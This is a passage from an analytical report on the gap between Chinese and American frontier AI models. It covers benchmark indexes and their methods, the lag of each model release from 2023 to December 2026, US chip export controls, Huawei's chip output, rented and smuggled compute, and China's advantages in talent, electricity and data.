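Training on public tests probably explains part of the difference between the public and private results, and distillation may also raise some scores more than others. But the private benchmarks also covered different subjects, including all three reasoning benchmarks, where the lag was largest. People who run private tests also tend to use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, so that the developers never see the questions. Some hosts run the models slightly worse than the developers do, which would make the lag look longer. The public figure therefore probably understates the lag, and the private one may overstate it somewhat.

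### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can track the gap for long. Models from 2023 would fail almost everything in a test written for 2026, while a test from 2023 is too easy to separate today's best models. The research group Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) to link older and newer tests. The index combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

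*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles CAISI's but works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each AI model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score is

σ(α(C − D)).

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it. Its slope measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% with a slope of 0.1 and 95% with a slope of 0.3. Steep benchmarks are good at telling similar models apart, but only when the models' capabilities are near the benchmark's difficulty.

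Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the published scores. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. If an old model was run on tests A and B and a new one on tests C and D, a third model run on B and C puts all four tests on one scale. The scale is arbitrary, like Arena's, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

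Epoch AI calculates a Chinese model's lag from the date when American models first reached the same score. Giving the lag as a single number of months understates the uncertainty. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek's V3.2 a score of 144.6, with a plausible range of 141.0 to 147.2. American models took about 14 months to get from 130 to 150, or about 1.5 points a month, so the range for V3.2 covers about four months of American progress. The average lag across many models is more reliable than the lag of any one model.

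The ECI's main advantage over the Intelligence Index is that nobody chooses the weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the results. If Chinese labs gain more than American ones from practising on public tests, a statistical model fitted to those tests will understate how far they lag. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that a model's ECI score can also change when Epoch AI adds other models. The measured lag between past models can therefore change without any retesting.

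Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, discloses that Google DeepMind funded and took part in the work on the method. The index ranks Google's own models, but the method estimates its weights from the data, so a sponsor has little room to favour them. Artificial Analysis has since launched a Progress Index, alongside version 5 of the Intelligence Index, that also uses item response theory to compare models released years apart.

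Kimi K3's estimated lag behind the American frontier depended heavily on the index. It was about 1.5 months on the Intelligence Index of July 2026, by scaling01's estimate, and about five months on the ECI. The ECI estimate was preliminary and used few benchmarks, but it was probably the better guide to general ability because the Intelligence Index then gave most of its weight to agents and coding.

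### Unreleased models, cost and reliability

Public indexes can include only models that someone outside the lab has tested. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* warns that its figure probably understates the gap when leading labs have stronger unpublished models. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

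Chinese labs also have unreleased models, so the lag between public releases equals the lag between the labs' internal models only if both sides wait equally long before release. scaling01 thinks American labs wait longer because they do more safety testing and face legal uncertainty over their most dangerous models. If so, the true lag is longer than the public one, perhaps by a month or more.

Most indexes also leave out cost. Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task in the Intelligence Index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But on a set of long office tasks, it took an average of 56 minutes per task, about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its lower price may matter less to users who need answers quickly.

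The same model can also get very different scores depending on how much computing its user pays for. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher on version 5 of the Intelligence Index at its maximum setting than at its low setting, while its cost rises from $0.98 to $10.04 per task. At the low setting it would therefore score about 35, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46. The American lead of 12 points depends on using the maximum setting, at about $10 a task.

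Average scores can hide how often a model fails. In the British and American cyber tests, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A list of models that have ever completed the attack would include Kimi K3 and the two best American models, although Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and the American models in six and seven, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

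How much that difference matters depends on the user. Kimi K3 succeeds in about one attempt in ten, so an attacker who can retry undetected has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. A company that wants a long job done properly the first time would find the same model almost useless.

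## How has the gap changed since 2023?

Chinese models were more than a year behind American ones in early 2024 and about four months behind in January 2025. Since then the lag has grown and shrunk several times, but an American model has always led the broad indexes. On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind on one of these indexes, and the gap in scores had widened over the autumn.

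### Which models matched which

The table pairs leading Chinese releases with American models of about the same ability. Two of the lags come from AI researcher Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. Both are lags at release, counted to the day the Chinese model's weights became public.

| Chinese model | Date | American model of similar ability | Date | Lag | Source |
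|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to pass GPT-4 | May 2024 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1-preview | September 2024 | 130 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | about 7 months | Epoch AI scores |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |
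| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | February and March 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 (weights in November) | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |

The rows use different tests, so the lags can't be read as a single trend. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index but 95 days, or about three months, behind on the one Raschka used. Most of the apparent fall from five months to two between K3 and K3.1 Pro therefore comes from the change of measure.

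On the Progress Index alone, the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. But these three releases span almost two years, so the lag could have changed a lot between them, and it did grow in late 2025.

### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1

Chinese labs took 14 months to pass GPT-4, although American labs did not move far ahead in that time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 on the paper's combination of four tests, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

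By then, OpenAI had advanced the frontier by releasing o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, counted from the release of o1-preview. But Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 was still 12 points short of the frontier on difficult reasoning tests such as competition mathematics. DeepSeek closed that gap only with a revised R1 in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview. R1 was therefore about four months behind in general ability, but DeepSeek took twice as long to catch up in the hardest reasoning.

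### The lag grows in late 2025

On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese models hardly improved in the second half of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's V3.2 followed between September and December and scored between 144.6 and 145.3. Over the same months the best American score rose from about 147 to 154.

According to Epoch AI, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, by the end of that year. The lag was therefore more than eight months, about twice as long as it had been for DeepSeek's R1.

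Small score changes can shift the exact figure, because Epoch AI treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. It later raised V3.2's score to 146.5 and o3's to 147.3. Those scores are close enough to count as a match, so the lag at the end of 2025 could be months shorter.

Moonshot's own results for Kimi K2 Thinking suggested that the company had caught up. According to Mint's *What is Kimi AI?*, the model scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5. It also beat GPT-5 on a test of web research, by 60.2% to 54.9%.

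CAISI considered K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, which was less than three months old. K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93% to 92%, and came within about three points of it on graduate-level science. It trailed by more on tasks that take many steps, solving 56% of the programming problems in SWE-Bench Verified to GPT-5's 63%, and 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench to GPT-5's 73.5%. Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, also beat it on both of these benchmarks.

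### Why Epoch AI and CAISI give different lags

Epoch AI has published three averages that look like a series:

- **Seven months** for Chinese models behind American ones, from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months.
- **Three months** for open-weight models behind the frontier, from January 2023 to October 2025.
- **Four months** for open-weight models behind closed ones, from January to May 2026.

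The second and third figures suggest that China's lag behind the United States grew slightly. The average difference in score also grew, from about 7 points to 8. Comparing the first figure with the last would suggest that China had gained three months, but the second and third are a fairer comparison because both concern open-weight models.

Neither average is purely about China. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, shortens the earlier average because it was only 71 days behind by Raschka's measure. Both averages also leave out closed Chinese models, though this made little difference in April 2026, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6.

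Epoch AI also used an easier standard for the 2026 figure. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. Epoch AI says the average lag would have been six months if it had instead required the open-weight model to have a higher estimated score. That is closer to the lag the scores imply, since at 14 points a year the frontier takes about seven months to rise by 8 points.

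CAISI's lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is longer partly because CAISI starts counting from an earlier date, which can add three months even when it and Epoch AI agree on how good a model is. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the best American score barely moved until Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Its lag is more than eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, the last big American advance it had matched. CAISI dated V4 Pro this way. Epoch AI instead counts from the day American models moved clearly ahead of the Chinese model's score, which gives Kimi K2.6 a lag of five months.

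### GLM-5.2 in June 2026

CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues used different tests and also found a six-month gap, with GLM-5.2 surpassing GPT-5.2, so this estimate is among the more reliable ones.

The apparent two-month narrowing of the gap between V4 Pro in April and GLM-5.2 in June is less certain. In between, CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro was weak, from its tests. On the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, about the same as V4 Pro's 44%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%.

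Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Cloutier and colleagues see a long-term trend in which open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each era of AI as in the one before. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six to pass GPT-5.2. The trend covers only three eras, and Meta, an American company, was the one that caught up in the first. GLM-5.2's six months is also well over half of 8.5, so it did not catch up twice as fast.

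More importantly, they measure how long Chinese labs take to match the first model of an era, and that model is soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. If American labs are also moving faster, Chinese labs can match each era's first model sooner without getting closer to the latest one.

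### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closest to ending the American lead. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on 17 July with a score of 57, behind Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Axios noted that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China lagged by six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up in frontier AI, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

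K3 did well on at least one test that Moonshot could not have practised on. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 was rated 1543 on a private set of long office tasks, second only to Fable 5 at 1574. By the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win only about 54% of comparisons between them. Cloutier and colleagues found K3 slightly ahead of Fable 5 on their own combination of agent tests, though they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

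K3 was much weaker in advanced mathematics. scaling01 reports that it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. He also warned that "the months are denser now", meaning that each month brings more progress than it used to.

The gap was widest in cyber ability, where K3 was a clear advance for China but still far from the frontier. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI. GLM-5.2 reached step 11. On ExploitBench, the test with 41 real software flaws, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's own run of that test in the same month.

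Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were catching up in cyber ability. In July it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October, when the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different methods, so their figures do not show that the lag grew again.

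According to UK AISI, the lag in cyber ability gives defenders time to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. That time is short. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

### From third to ninth in two months

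By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis' index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models.

A revision of the index that month also put K3 further behind. On the new version, K3 scored 44, Fable 5 scored 50, and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis. K3 was nine points behind the leaders, compared with three in July. About half of the increase came from the revision, which doubled Fable 5's lead over K3 from three points to six although neither model had changed. The rest came from the new American models. This split is approximate because the two versions of the index use different scales.

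Other Chinese releases that summer looked stronger at first than they did later. In early August, the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max appeared to match or beat Fable 5. In September, a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters scored 40 on the revised index, ten points below Fable 5.

China no longer depends on one exceptional company. Chinese developers released five notable models in eight weeks that summer, and Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told the Los Angeles Times that China now seemed to have "a repeatable system" for building models close to the frontier. The strongest Chinese models of 2025 and 2026 in the table also came from three different companies. If one lab fails or changes course, another can probably take its place within months.

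### The position in December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better Chinese open-weight model had followed by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, according to Raschka. K3.1 Pro had launched as an online service in late October, when the lag was under eight weeks.

These lags are short, but the difference in score is large. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. American labs had reached Ergo's level in June and K3.1 Pro's in early September, so they took about 12 weeks to gain those 14 points. They gained the next 31 in no more than 13 weeks. Progress comes in jumps, so these rates are rough, but they suggest that Chinese labs will need more than three months to match Fable 5.2 unless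 they also speed up.

The American lead over K3.1 Pro also grew on Artificial Analysis' main index. It was 12 points at the end of October and 18 about a month later, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and K3.1 Pro 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI, Google and Meta also had models ahead of K3.1 Pro.

Tom's Hardware warns that tighter American restrictions could widen the lag to nine months, but it gives no calculation to support this forecast. It also presents Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months as a gap in overall intelligence, although Epoch AI measured only cyber ability.

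By contrast, an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence found that the American lead had shrunk. On LiveBench, a test that covers several subjects, it fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. LiveBench scores start from a true zero, so the percentage is more meaningful than Stanford's 2.7%. But both models already answer more than four-fifths of the questions correctly, which leaves the test little room to show how far ahead the better one is.

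Raschka's figure would probably be longer on harder private tests. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag on such tests was almost twice as long. If the same were true of K3.1 Pro, its 93-day lag would become about six months. This is an upper estimate, because the Progress Index may already include some private tests.

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max could shorten the lag, but Raschka's comparison leaves it out because Alibaba has not released its weights. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched the model in mid-November and claimed its performance rivals that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But later that month, Tom's Hardware still named Moonshot's K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' index and described users' response to Qwen4-Max as lukewarm. There is therefore no good evidence that Alibaba sells a much stronger model than Moonshot does.

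The true lag is longer by an unknown amount because American labs have unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after it finished training Mythos, and note that OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 218 days after training. Long delays are therefore not new, and they don't explain why Chinese models looked closer in 2026 than in 2023.

### Closing, steady or widening?

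The gap has narrowed a great deal since 2023 on every measure, but most of that happened by January 2025. In July 2026, K3 was still months behind in mathematics and cyber ability. The claim that China erased the American lead that month relied on tests of coding and office work, and it does not hold up.

Since early 2025, China's lag appears to have risen and fallen without a clear long-term trend. Most broad estimates fall between two and nine months. The lag grew in late 2025, shrank from spring to autumn 2026, and then started to grow again as new American models appeared. Part of this fluctuation is due to the timing of releases.

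The gap has widened more clearly in scores than in time, at least since the summer of 2026. It is too early to tell whether the time lag has also begun to grow lastingly. The lag will have stayed near three months if a Chinese model matches Fable 5.2 by about March 2027, but it will have roughly doubled if that takes until the summer of 2027.

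## What keeps Chinese labs behind, and what keeps them close?

Chinese labs are behind mainly because they have far fewer advanced chips than American labs. They have stayed within months of the frontier partly because following costs less than leading, and partly because they still use American technology. They rent and smuggle American chips, and American officials accuse them of training on the output of American models.

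### American export controls

Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has tightened its controls on AI chips several times, often after Chinese buyers found a way around them. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then slightly modified its products and sold China the A800 and H800, which made DeepSeek's rise possible. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, blames this on errors in the controls' technical limits.

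In October 2023 the department switched to limiting chips by performance density, a measure of computing power relative to chip size. It also extended its licence requirements to 43 countries to stop resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which is better suited to running finished models than to training them.

In December 2024 Washington extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. The plan had leaked in July, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the controls took effect. Huawei also got around export controls by using a Chinese proxy company to order from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. TSMC made about 3 million processor dies (the pieces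 of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei this way. Heim estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about a million Nvidia H100 chips.

Analysts usually compare computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a chip Nvidia first shipped in 2022. They convert a chip to this unit by dividing its peak operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

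Under President Trump, the United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls. In April 2025 the government required licences even for the H20, according to Okdiario's *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial*. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter that ended that July. In September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, but in November it suspended that rule for a year after trade talks with Beijing, according to Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

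Part of China's chip shortage is its own choice. In January 2026 Washington began considering licences for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Exporters had to show that the sales would not disadvantage American customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Beijing then in effect blocked H200 imports so that companies would buy Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

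### Why Huawei can't fill the gap

Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and each one is weaker. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, with each doing about a seventh as much computing. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production. Of its 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled, and 750,000 use slower memory that limits which tasks they do well. The stockpile should run out this year. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has started producing a generation of HBM that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but the Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth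 of its output is usable.

The processors are the second problem. American-led controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC can. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that 26% of the chips SMIC makes work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

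Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 shows why more memory alone won't let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a total advantage of about 200 times. By 2028 its memory advantage should fall to 11 times, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte should rise to nine times, leaving a total advantage of about 100 times. These figures leave out smuggled and slower memory. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be no more than 18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

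The comparison slightly understates China's position, because other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, also design AI chips. It may overstate Huawei's, since Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and gets less out of the same hardware. An earlier Epoch AI analysis described Chinese chip software as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

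Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026).

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
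| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Projected capacity | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate the site's power. It then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. The result could be wrong by a fair amount, but only an enormous error would close a fourteenfold gap.

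Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt as a Chinese site does. The projections don't show China catching up, since Horinger in 2028 would have about 8% of the capacity expected at Colossus 2 in 2027.

### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

Huawei's chips are more competitive at running finished models than at training new ones. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and said the chips already handled large volumes of customer traffic. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that each chip earned about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* puts that at about 37% of what an unnamed competing chip earned.

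TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the competitor as an Nvidia Blackwell chip and explains why the result is better than the Huawei chip's raw computing power suggests. The Ascend has 17% of the peak computing power of Nvidia's GB200 but half the memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from memory. A model must read a large part of its parameters from memory for each piece of text it produces, so writing an answer depends heavily on bandwidth. Training depends more on raw computing power, where Huawei is weakest.

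Earning 37% as much per chip could still be good business. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. If so, DeepSeek earns roughly three-quarters as much per dollar spent on chips, before it pays for electricity.

Progress in training on Chinese chips is slower. DeepSeek struggled early on to train on Huawei's Ascend chips and returned to Nvidia, although Huawei had sent engineers to help. According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei later said that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4 Flash, a smaller model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a larger claim by the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. But when DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, the South China Morning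 Post reported that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but for years renting them abroad seemed legal. The 2023 rules banned exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, but did not say whether that covered renting out the chips' computing power. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes, and their data centres served Chinese customers.

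The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, puts China's total AI compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million of these abroad and that smuggled chips make up about a fifth of the total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* similarly estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute that labs can use to train the most advanced models. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese labs used Blackwell chips for six leading models. Chinese labs can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

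Both estimates involve a lot of guesswork because smuggling is secret. In 2025 Heim wrote that even the highest estimates of smuggling usually involved tens of thousands of chips, while IFP's figure implies the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s. Newer chips count as several H100s each, and smuggling may have grown, but some of the difference probably comes from the estimation method.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Companies now need a licence to supply these chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company more compute than about 760 H100s provide. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owners start renting them to Chinese customers. It also requires licences for shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote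 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

ChinaTalk thinks the rule could add six months to the American lead if enforced, but is unsure that the Commerce Department will enforce it. WilmerHale doubts that the department has the legal authority to regulate remote access, since it had asked Congress for a new law to do so. Chinese companies may also get around the rule through middlemen in countries such as Kazakhstan.

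### Why sixteen times the compute buys only months

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking and that OpenAI used about 7 × 10²⁵, roughly 17 times as many, to train GPT-5. Both labs have released stronger models since those two came out in 2025, but IFP puts the overall American advantage in training compute at a similar level, about 16 times. Kimi K2 Thinking was nevertheless only about seven months behind on Epoch AI's index.

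The two facts fit together because the frontier moves so quickly. Suppose the compute that both countries' labs use for training quadruples every year, and better methods make each operation three times as productive. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and the same methods will reach the leader's present level in

log 16 / log 12 ≈ 1.1 years, or about 13 months.

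These growth rates are only illustrative, but IFP also calculates that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). It measures the actual lead at six and a half months. Fast progress explains why the lag is not several years, and IFP credits distillation with cutting it roughly in half.

Training compute is also only a rough guide to a model's ability. Grok 4 used about seven times as much as GPT-5 but did not score higher on Epoch AI's index. And a Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one important model. Heim compares compute to a factory's production lines. A company with fewer lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many products or serve as many customers, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.

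### Money, pay and staff

American companies also spend far more. Goldman Sachs projected that five American technology groups would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. In 2025, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The private investment figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out Chinese state funds.

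The start-ups feel the shortage of money most. Alibaba and Tencent have other income and, reportedly, large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are unprofitable and have to keep releasing impressive models to raise more money, according to the Hindustan Times. A chip shortage that delays a model can therefore leave them short of money too.

Qian reports that Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American labs, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Low pay makes it harder to attract researchers from abroad, but it lets a small company survive on much less revenue. DeepSeek built R1 with about 200 employees, so a lab can stay close to the frontier without a large staff.

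### Do talent, electricity and data favour China?

Qian argues that China's engineers, power stations and data are all weaker advantages than they seem. Many Americans who think China will overtake the United States point to these three advantages.

Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later, according to a study Qian cites. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so China's universities train many of its competitors' staff.

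Counting how many of the researchers who emigrated before 2019 have returned is a poor way to measure China's AI talent, because it leaves out graduates who never left. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. China therefore probably has enough talent to follow the American frontier closely, and its researchers' main handicap is having fewer chips for testing new ideas.

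The case that electricity helps Chinese labs keep up is stronger. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and Heffernan reports that in 2025 it added more than eight times as much new generating capacity. Its data centres usually take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has asked why China can't just use four or ten times as many weaker chips if energy is practically free.

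ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* answers that China can't make that many chips. Horinger's figures support this and show that China could power a site to match Colossus 2 much more easily than it could supply the processors. At Horinger's efficiency, the site would need about 2.3 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of the 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity China already has. It would also need chips equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, more than Huawei will make in all of 2026.

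Electricity could matter more later if the United States runs short of it. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028, almost as much as the 56 gigawatts they have now. A shortage that large would leave some American chips idle and reduce the country's lead in compute. It would not give China more chips, though, so Heffernan's view that energy will decide the contest depends on Chinese chipmakers improving faster than Epoch AI expects.

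China's supposed advantage in data is the weakest of the three. Chinese and American labs both train their models first on text from the internet, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat also keep outsiders from collecting their content. Surveillance cameras and payment systems produce enormous amounts of data, but models learn little about programming or mathematics from it. For those skills, labs need carefully designed tasks and expert answers, and Qian finds that China's industry for producing them is at a much earlier stage than America's. Factory data might give China an edge in robotics, but it would not help much with today's language models.

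### The advantages of following

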